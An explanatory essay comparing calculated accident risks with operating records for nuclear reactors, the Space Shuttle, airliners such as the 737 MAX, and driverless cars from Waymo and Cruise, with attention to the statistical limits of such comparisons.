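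The US record can't show whether the remaining gap is real. At a rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%, so Three Mile Island was somewhat unlucky but not very surprising. If the true rate were five times higher, the chance would be 62%. From the US record, Siu and colleagues estimate a 90% range of about 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which includes the calculated average. There were more than 3,000 reactor-years without core damage after Three Mile Island, but by the rule of three that only puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

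The worldwide record fits the calculated rate less well. At one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 0.8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more, as occurred, would be about 4%. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about 18%. One reason to exclude it is that nobody had calculated a rate of one in 20,000 for a Soviet reactor of that type, but leaving out an accident after it has happened is a dubious way to test a rate, since every accident turns out to have had special causes.

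So the average for operating US plants may be about right or several times too low. An error of that size would fit within a PRA's uncertainty range. Siu and colleagues report that in most full PRAs from the 1980s, the 95th percentile was at least about ten times the 5th, and those ranges usually covered only uncertainty about the model's input values.

### Whether old accidents can refute a new design

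Raju's 15,247 reactor-years included none from the EPR or the AP1000. If their designers had removed the main causes of past accidents, the old record would be weak evidence of their accident risk. The 1975 study warned against applying its figure to the reactors of 2000, because later designs would probably be safer.

Raju anticipated this objection and repeated the calculation with a rate that fell exponentially as the industry gained experience. With Fukushima counted once, the probability that the rate had fallen as low as the EPR's figure was still only about 10⁻¹¹. But he had almost ruled out the vendors' figure before he looked at any accidents, because he assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. That assumption limits the rate in 2012 to at most about 12 times lower than the historical average, whereas the EPR's figure is over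 500 times lower. The calculation also describes the fleet of 2012 as a whole, and a new design could be much safer than the fleet.

The accident record therefore neither refutes nor supports the new figures. Showing by operation alone that the EPR's core damage frequency is below 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident, or nearly 10,000 years even if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were EPRs. Raju makes the same point about India, where officials had called the safety record impeccable after a few hundred reactor-years. He calculates that 394 reactor-years without an accident give only about 33% confidence that the accident rate is below one in 1,000.

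The calculation could still be wrong, a point Ord and colleagues made about particle accelerators. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the EPR's analysts missed something that leaves it no safer than the reactors Rose and Sweeting counted. That chance alone adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, almost four times the calculated total. The 1 in 100 is invented, but it doesn't look too high. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of the significant precursors (events that went part of the way to an accident) at US plants from 2000 to 2010 were missing from the plants' PRAs. New reactors may well be many times safer than old ones, and the PRA gives reasons to think so, but it can't justify a figure as low as seven in ten million, or stating that figure to two decimal places.

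### Why the parts agree better than the total

The figures used in a PRA have matched operating experience much better than its totals have. Siu and colleagues describe a series of NRC studies which found that the failure rates of components in operation generally agreed with the rates PRAs had used. Another series compared PRA estimates for whole safety systems with operating experience. The two were reasonably consistent for four of the five system types, and there was too little experience to judge the fifth. Early analysts' guesses about how often some initiating events would happen turned out to be too high.

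As Siu and colleagues admit, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the component rates came from operating experience. It works because components are roughly exchangeable. One plant's motor-driven pump is much like another's and does much the same job, and there are hundreds of recorded failures to count. Whole plants differ more, since each has its own layout, site and staff, and hardly any have had the accident in question.

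The calculated total also depends on which accidents analysts thought to include. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems for two reactors. The Reactor Safety Study, published later that year, gave the fire only a cursory analysis, and PRAs included detailed fire models only after engineers had studied what happened. Around 1990 a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power, which most earlier PRAs had not considered. Both discoveries raised the calculated risk without changing the failure rates of the parts. About a quarter of the relevant events in Wheatley and colleagues' database happened when the reactor was not at full power.

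Correct component data can also give a wrong total if the analyst combines them wrongly. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) examines the usual practice of multiplying the rate of initiating events by the average fraction of time a plant's protection is unavailable. This is right only if initiating events are no more likely when the protection is down. Suppose, with invented figures, that for half the year initiating events occur at a rate of one a year and protection is unavailable 0.01% of the time. In the other, stormy half, both figures are nine times as high. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0025 accidents a year, but the true rate is 0.0041.

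Wortman and colleagues conclude that the standard calculation is biased towards optimism, and that operating records contain too little data to correct it. They also doubt that a constant core damage frequency exists for a plant whose climate, equipment and procedures keep changing. A careful PRA can avoid part of the problem by modelling the storm itself as the initiating event, including its effects on the plant's protection, but this again requires somebody to think of the storm.

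### Ranking weaknesses

Siu and colleagues flatly deny that PRAs predict the future. They compare a PRA to a probability model of two dice, from which a gambler can learn that seven is the most likely total but not what the next roll will be. On this view, an accident that was unlikely according to a PRA does not prove the PRA wrong.

That is true of one roll, but repeated double sixes would give a gambler reason to doubt the model. Siu and colleagues also use their average to estimate the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year, or 5% in ten years if nothing changes, which most people would call a prediction. Regulators in several countries also set numerical limits for calculated core damage frequency, so the totals affect decisions.

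The NRC defends PRA mainly as a way for engineers to find weaknesses and choose between remedies. PRAs showed that losing all AC power was a major danger, and in 1988 the agency began to require plants to withstand such a blackout for a set time. PRAs also showed that some rules about explosive gases had little benefit at certain plants, and the agency relaxed those rules. Siu and colleagues consider worldwide counts too coarse for this work, since engineers can't use a count to work out which valve to replace. But they accept that a large gap between counted and calculated rates should make analysts re-examine their models.

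Comparisons are also less sensitive to error than totals. To judge a proposed change, analysts run the same model with and without it and subtract one core damage frequency from the other. If the model overstates the risk from pipe breaks, it does so in both runs, so the error cancels when the change doesn't involve pipes. NRC guidance treats an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as very small, although no one could observe such a difference in operation.

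If a PRA leaves out an accident that a proposed change would affect, the comparison of risk with and without the change will be wrong. A PRA that left out floods would show no benefit from moving a plant's generators from the basement to higher ground, and the engineers would probably spend the money on something else.

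## The Space Shuttle and airliners, where predictions met service experience

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews. The world's airlines operate about that many flights every two minutes. The Shuttle had accidents often enough to show that the worst predictions were wrong, and airliners fly so much that analysts can measure even a very low accident rate.

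### What NASA expected of the Shuttle

The Shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of such a loss. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

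These figures could already be checked against earlier rocket flights. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature solid-fuel rockets, and that special care might get it below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had no crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

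Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Some failures would be survivable, but he saw no reason to put the risk from all three engines below 1 in 500, even before adding the risk from known but unfixed faults. The manufacturer's engineers had estimated 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000.

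The 24 flights before Challenger gave the managers almost no support. By the rule of three, they showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 8. The flights had also produced warnings, because hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring did not fail until it was cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

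NASA had little interest in calculating the risk either. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

The second loss came in 2003, when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95% range from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits this record well, since it gives a 39% chance of two or more losses. The managers' estimate gives a chance of less than one in a million.

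### The risk in hindsight

That average treats all 135 flights as having the same failure rate, but NASA kept changing the Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) therefore took the PRA from the end of the programme, adjusted it for the design at earlier dates, and recalculated the risk of losing the vehicle and crew. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for the 133rd. A newspaper account reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly higher early risks, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

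If the risk of losing a vehicle was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have expected to lose two or three in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing no more than one was 27%, so the record is consistent with the calculation.

Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps. It barely changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett describe the larger steps in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The redesign after Challenger cut the calculated risk by about 40%. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank in the late 1990s, more debris hit the orbiter and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

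They also list the forecasts that analysts had made along the way.

| Date | Basis | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | First in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar PRA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

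Of the forecasts made before Columbia, only the 1983 one, which made more use of past failures, came within a factor of four of the early risk Hamlin later calculated. The PRA with the lowest risk estimate dates from about the time the foam change was raising the risk.

The hindsight figures depend heavily on knowing how the two Shuttles were lost. Benjamin and colleagues reran the calculation as if neither accident had happened, replacing the early probabilities of booster failure and debris damage with the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme. They concluded that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given. If the real risk was 1 in 10, that PRA would have given about 1 in 50. The PRA figure is a guess about what analysts would have believed in 1986, since nobody had done a detailed PRA by then.

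John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Nobody could have known the exact figure, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers knew before Challenger that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the orbiter. People had given these known accident sequences probabilities that were far too low, partly because earlier flights had survived.

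In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism of the 1990s PRAs on their neglect of human causes, such as inadequate testing. Their graph compares those PRAs with Hamlin's calculation, which they call the "actual" risk, so it compares one model with another.

### When a model agrees with the record

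By 2009, almost 200 engineers, astronauts and other specialists had contributed to the Shuttle's probabilistic risk assessment. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the risk of loss at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They note that this agrees well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65.

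The agreement is weak evidence for the model. Its analysts knew about both losses, and its estimate of 1 in 85 was for the improved Shuttle of 2009, while most of the 129 flights used riskier versions. The Shuttle made only 22 flights after Columbia, all without a loss, which by the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 7. There were far too few flights to confirm a range as narrow as the model's.

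The PRA was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk. It estimated the chance of a fatal strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris at 1 in 277, about 31% of the total risk. Debris during ascent was the largest risk in the previous version but only the third largest in this one, because NASA had reduced foam loss and could now inspect and repair the vehicle in orbit or send a rescue mission.

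Other rockets also failed much more often at first than later. Benjamin and colleagues counted failures in 19 families of launch vehicle between 1957 and 1999. About 28% of early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The Atlas rocket failed on ten of its first 19 flights. The Delta did much better because its designers started from an existing rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

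In a shorter 2014 conference version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these histories. For a new design built under heavy time pressure, where cost and schedule matter at least as much as safety, they suggest adding about four times the calculated risk, and up to nine times in extreme cases. After 125 flights, if the failure rate has levelled off, they suggest adding nothing. The multipliers come from a handful of programmes, most of them in spaceflight.

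### One in a billion on paper

Airliner manufacturers have to argue for much lower rates. They list what each system does, consider how each function could fail, and classify every failure condition by its worst likely effect. A "major" condition, which makes the crew's job noticeably harder, may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single failure, however unlikely, may cause it.

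Nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so manufacturers mostly calculate it by multiplying the failure rates of redundant channels. Two channels that each fail once in about 32,000 hours are enough if they are independent, and manufacturers use fault trees and inspections for shared causes of failure to support the claim of independence. The sociologist John Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that redundancy shapes how regulators assess all complex technology, because it lets them calculate reliability that they cannot measure.

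Multiplying failure probabilities doesn't work for copies of a program, so aviation regulators accept a set of development rules instead. Software gets a level from A to E based on the worst effect an error in it could have, and the level determines how much work the developer must do. At level A, the current standard has 71 objectives, including tracing code back to its requirements and testing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Meeting these objectives doesn't produce a failure rate, and the fault tree normally contains no number for software faults. The calculated one in a billion for a computer-controlled system therefore mainly covers hardware failures.

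NASA eventually included software in the Shuttle's PRA. Orr, whose analysis contributed to this, quotes a risk of 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 for the 133rd. The errors he describes show how hard such figures are to calculate. In September 1981, astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. The fault, which had been present on the first flight, appeared only if the computers detected the third engine's failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second's. At the time of the Challenger accident, the software contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years, although most could not have killed anyone.

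### Why airliners crash so rarely

Jet airliners now have roughly one fatal accident in five million flights, or one in about 12 million hours, from all causes, including weather and pilot error. The one-in-a-billion requirement was meant to ensure about that rate for accidents caused by aircraft systems alone. The record therefore supports the safety of the systems as a whole, but not the figure for any one failure condition.

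In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer points out how strange it is that jetliners seem to achieve such reliability. He argues that engineers should be unable to achieve it on purpose, because tests and models always rest on judgments about what matters, and even the most careful assessment can miss errors in those judgments.

Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous amount of service. A new airliner mostly repeats design features that have flown for decades. When something fails, investigators find out why, and the manufacturer corrects it across the fleet and in later designs. On this account, much of the confidence in an airliner's safety that seems to come from the calculations comes from the lessons of past crashes and near misses. Downer concludes that these practices transfer poorly to other dangerous technologies, so aviation's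 success is no reason to trust a similar calculation for a machine that has been built in small numbers and has seen little service.

Delta's good start and Concorde's history both fit this explanation. Concorde was an unusual, supersonic design with a very small fleet, and it had a fatal accident in 2000 after fewer than 100,000 flights in total. Its accident rate was far worse than that of ordinary airliners, although a single accident is not enough to estimate it precisely.

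### The 737 MAX

The accident record of older Boeing 737s was a poor guide to the risk of the 737 MAX, even though the MAX seemed to be a gradual change to an aircraft that had been in service since the 1960s. The previous generation had roughly one fatal accident in ten million flights. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, after the whole fleet had made only about half a million flights. That accident rate was about 40 times the previous generation's.

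The difference came from MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled at steep angles. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that reading was false.

Boeing's safety assessment had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, so relying on one sensor was acceptable. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds, counter it with the trim switches on the control column, and cut off power to the tail's motor if necessary. Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard moved the tail but did not reproduce the other effects of a bad sensor. In the accidents, the crews also faced a shaking control column and warnings about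 speed and altitude, while MCAS activated repeatedly.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption about pilots' reaction time. The final report of the House Transportation Committee describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum movement of the tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

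The analysts misjudged what would happen after the sensor failed, so a better estimate of its failure rate would have made their calculation more precise but still wrong. None of the other mistakes was about how often a part fails either.

### The regulator's forecast

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to a false activation, in a directive dated 7 November 2018. It also estimated the risk to the fleet, using a method that FlightGlobal identifies as its Transport Aircraft Risk Assessment Methodology, which projects a known fault over an aircraft type's remaining life. According to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), the agency's December analysis predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for a fleet of 4,800 if nobody improved the aircraft. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could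 Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency also concluded 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds.

If every aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for the full 45 years, 15.4 accidents would mean one every 42 million hours. That rate is about 24 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, and it would be higher if the aircraft flew fewer hours. The estimate was still probably too low, because at one accident every 42 million hours, a fleet of about 350 aircraft flying 250 hours a month each would have had less than a 1% chance of another such crash between December and March.

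The assumption about crews probably explains much of this. If one crew in 100 would lose control, 15.4 accidents correspond to about 1,540 false activations, or one in 420,000 hours. By the time regulators grounded the MAX, it had flown somewhat more than a million hours and three crews had faced a false activation, roughly the same rate. But two of those three crews lost their aircraft. One of the two was the Ethiopian crew, the only one of the three to fly after the directive and so the only test of the FAA's assumption in service.

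Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft once it had this estimate. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, defended the decision. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient. The forecast was alarming over 45 years but implied little danger in the next few months, so waiting for a software fix seemed reasonable.

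### The case for the assessments

An engineer who trusts the assessments could reply that Boeing applied the method badly to the MAX. If Boeing had classified the false activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded a design with one sensor, without any calculation. This is a good defence of the rule, but the classification depended on a judgment about how pilots would behave, and the assessment contained no reliable check on that judgment. Downer's argument is about this kind of error.

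A second reply is that some airliners have been safe from the start despite big changes. The Boeing 787 entered service in 2011 with a largely composite body and a new electrical system, and had no fatal accident until 2025. Experience with older aircraft can't explain the safety of parts those aircraft didn't have. But the 787 also gives reason to doubt the calculations. Boeing had estimated that its lithium-ion batteries would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, and two of them failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Nobody died, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation.

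Feynman's account of engines suggests that both sides are partly right. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then individual parts such as bearings, and then the whole engine, so they find most faults while they are still cheap to fix. NASA designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, and later struggled to find out why its turbine blades cracked. Clear-box work such as testing materials and parts first makes a machine safer whether or not anyone then multiplies the failure rates together.

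Slow design change also doesn't protect against bad workmanship. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found it ominous that such a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error had endangered a flight. The long record of earlier 737s applies to a new one only if the factory still builds 737s as carefully as before.

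## Driverless cars and the evidence from road miles

Unlike airliners, driverless cars do not follow decades of similar designs, and most of the evidence about their safety comes from counting crashes. One company's cars have now driven far enough for some of those counts to be informative.

### How many miles it would take

When driverless cars were still test vehicles, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, was written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would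 take more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks.

Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND researchers found that the 100-car fleet would need 225 years to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one. The fleet would drive about 5 billion miles in that time. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the cars about 44. Over a shorter distance, chance could easily produce a 20% difference.

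Testing for less serious outcomes takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. The human rates in the RAND study were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. But a fleet is unlikely to drive that far in traffic without anyone hitting it, and each crash adds to the required distance.

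Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before companies sold the cars to the public. Kalra expected the true test to be widespread deployment, which has since begun.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes the largest record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in those areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

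The 95% is the least certain of these figures because it comes from the fewest crashes. Waymo's rates imply about 3 crashes with a death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the counts are about 182 and 1,023, and the range is about 79% to 85%. (These are 95% ranges that treat the human figures as exact.)

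Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

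Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are rear-end collisions. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead, but has much less control over being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. A later one covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions at intersections. The overall estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost 40-fold.

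### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but this record does not pass their test because there has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo probably could not have prevented this, but the death still counts in a comparison that ignores fault.

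Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. By a rough calculation, it seems close to having enough. In data from four of Waymo's five areas, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles on surface streets. This is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every driver in a crash. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by now. If they have been in only one, that is good evidence of a lower rate. If they have been in two, Waymo would need a total of about 286 million miles to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Showing how much lower the rate is would take far longer.

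### Which human drivers to compare with

The data on human drivers come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The study is also the best outside check on Waymo's figures.

Crash records for people and for driverless cars cover different events. About half of all crashes between ordinary drivers go unreported, as do a third of those that cause injury, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until the rules changed in 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any contact to the US government. One report was about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

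Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

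The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes were serious enough for a police report. In 16% of the crashes they judged too minor, the company's filing mentioned the police anyway. If the study's overall percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 80 of them rather than 64, and the reduction is about 60%. But officers may attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi.

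The companies also wrote the crash descriptions. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify such reports and compared its answers with what the companies had entered in separate fields. In 46% of cases where the company had named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description never mentioned the police. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way because it tended to follow the companies' wording. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they can't recover facts that the companies left out.

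Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct its figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries this way, so if people also fail to report some of those crashes, those figures understate Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's study and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues differ most on the crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have higher crash rates. The IIHS figure uses only police reports and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. When each study uses its own figures for both Waymo's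 cars and human drivers, Waymo finds a 90% reduction and IIHS finds about 75%, though the IIHS result is based on only five Waymo crashes. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark gives a reduction of only 47%.

Comparing crash rates measured in different units can completely hide a reduction in crashes. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless-car company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse if its rate were compared with 1.9.

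Even a perfect benchmark of this kind describes average driving, including drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. In a study of about 25 million Waymo miles, cited by Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the gap.

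### Easier roads and empty seats

Waymo's cars may also have had an easier job. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars kept to slower streets, that would explain part of their low injury rate. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes the miles that either group drives at each speed limit or time of day, so Teoh and colleagues could not correct for these differences.

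Driverless cars also spend much of their time with nobody inside who could be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, Jang found that somebody was injured in 14% of those involving an empty driverless car and 44% of those involving an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Comparing only occupied cars removes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. This comparison covers only what happens once a crash has occurred, so it can't be applied directly to Waymo's crash rates.

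Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. Driverless cars also expose fewer people to crashes, which is a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues note that it could disappear if robotaxis add enough traffic.

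Jang also found differences that don't depend on how many people were in the car. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 19% to 56% of the human share, depending on which crashes he included. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the figure was 23% to 46%. His data covered several companies and show that driverless cars crash in different ways from people, but they can't show that driverless cars crash less often because they don't include mileage.

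### Miles from many versions

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Zhao and colleagues point out that a constant crash rate could still be a fair approximation if a car's safety depended mainly on simple backup systems that stayed the same while the rest of the software changed. Waymo defends pooling the versions on the grounds that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking to estimate its average benefit, and that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part.

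Both points are reasonable for judging how Waymo's cars have done so far, but a passenger wants to know about the version now on the road. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This drop could easily be chance, because the rates are based on 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second.

Growing mileage makes changes in crash rates easier to detect, but mostly for milder crashes. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly 9 million miles a month in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas alone. At the company's average rate, that should produce about six injury crashes a month, so an update that tripled the rate would soon be obvious. Serious injuries should occur only about once every ten months at the same mileage. If an update made them ten times as frequent, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing none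 in the first month. Waymo approves each software release using a safety case, a structured argument from tests and other evidence, rather than relying on the pooled record.

### The Cruise crash

A crash rate can also miss a dangerous fault. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

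This counts as one crash with an injury in a crash rate, and it would have counted the same way even if the taxi had stayed where it first stopped. The fault that caused the dragging therefore had no effect on the rate.

The fault was also unlikely to show up in ordinary driving, because it mattered only when someone was trapped under the car. Weeks earlier, Cruise had announced that its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. That could have been true, but all of Cruise's cars ran the same software, so any of them might have done the same thing in the same situation. An engineer who went through each kind of collision and asked what the car should do next might have found the fault without waiting for an accident.

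The official record of the crash was also incomplete at first. Cruise's early reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging, and the company later accepted a consent order over this. The rule of three requires that somebody notice and record every failure, and here the company reporting the crash had a strong interest in how it looked.

Cruise withdrew its driverless cars that month, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Teoh and colleagues had no usable mileage figures for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate. They judged that Cruise's cars were, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of their more serious driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. With only 41 Cruise crashes to examine, this is weak evidence of a real difference between the two companies' cars.

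### When test miles differ from ordinary miles

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) argues that a single accident rate per mile can be dangerously optimistic because it ignores the operating profile, the mix of conditions in which the cars drive. He proposes estimating a separate rate for each condition and combining the rates. He calls this a "white-box" model, but it only separates driving conditions and includes nothing about how the car works.

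His invented example has five driving conditions with different accident rates. Five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident, and the assessor updates both the accident rates and the expected mix of conditions.

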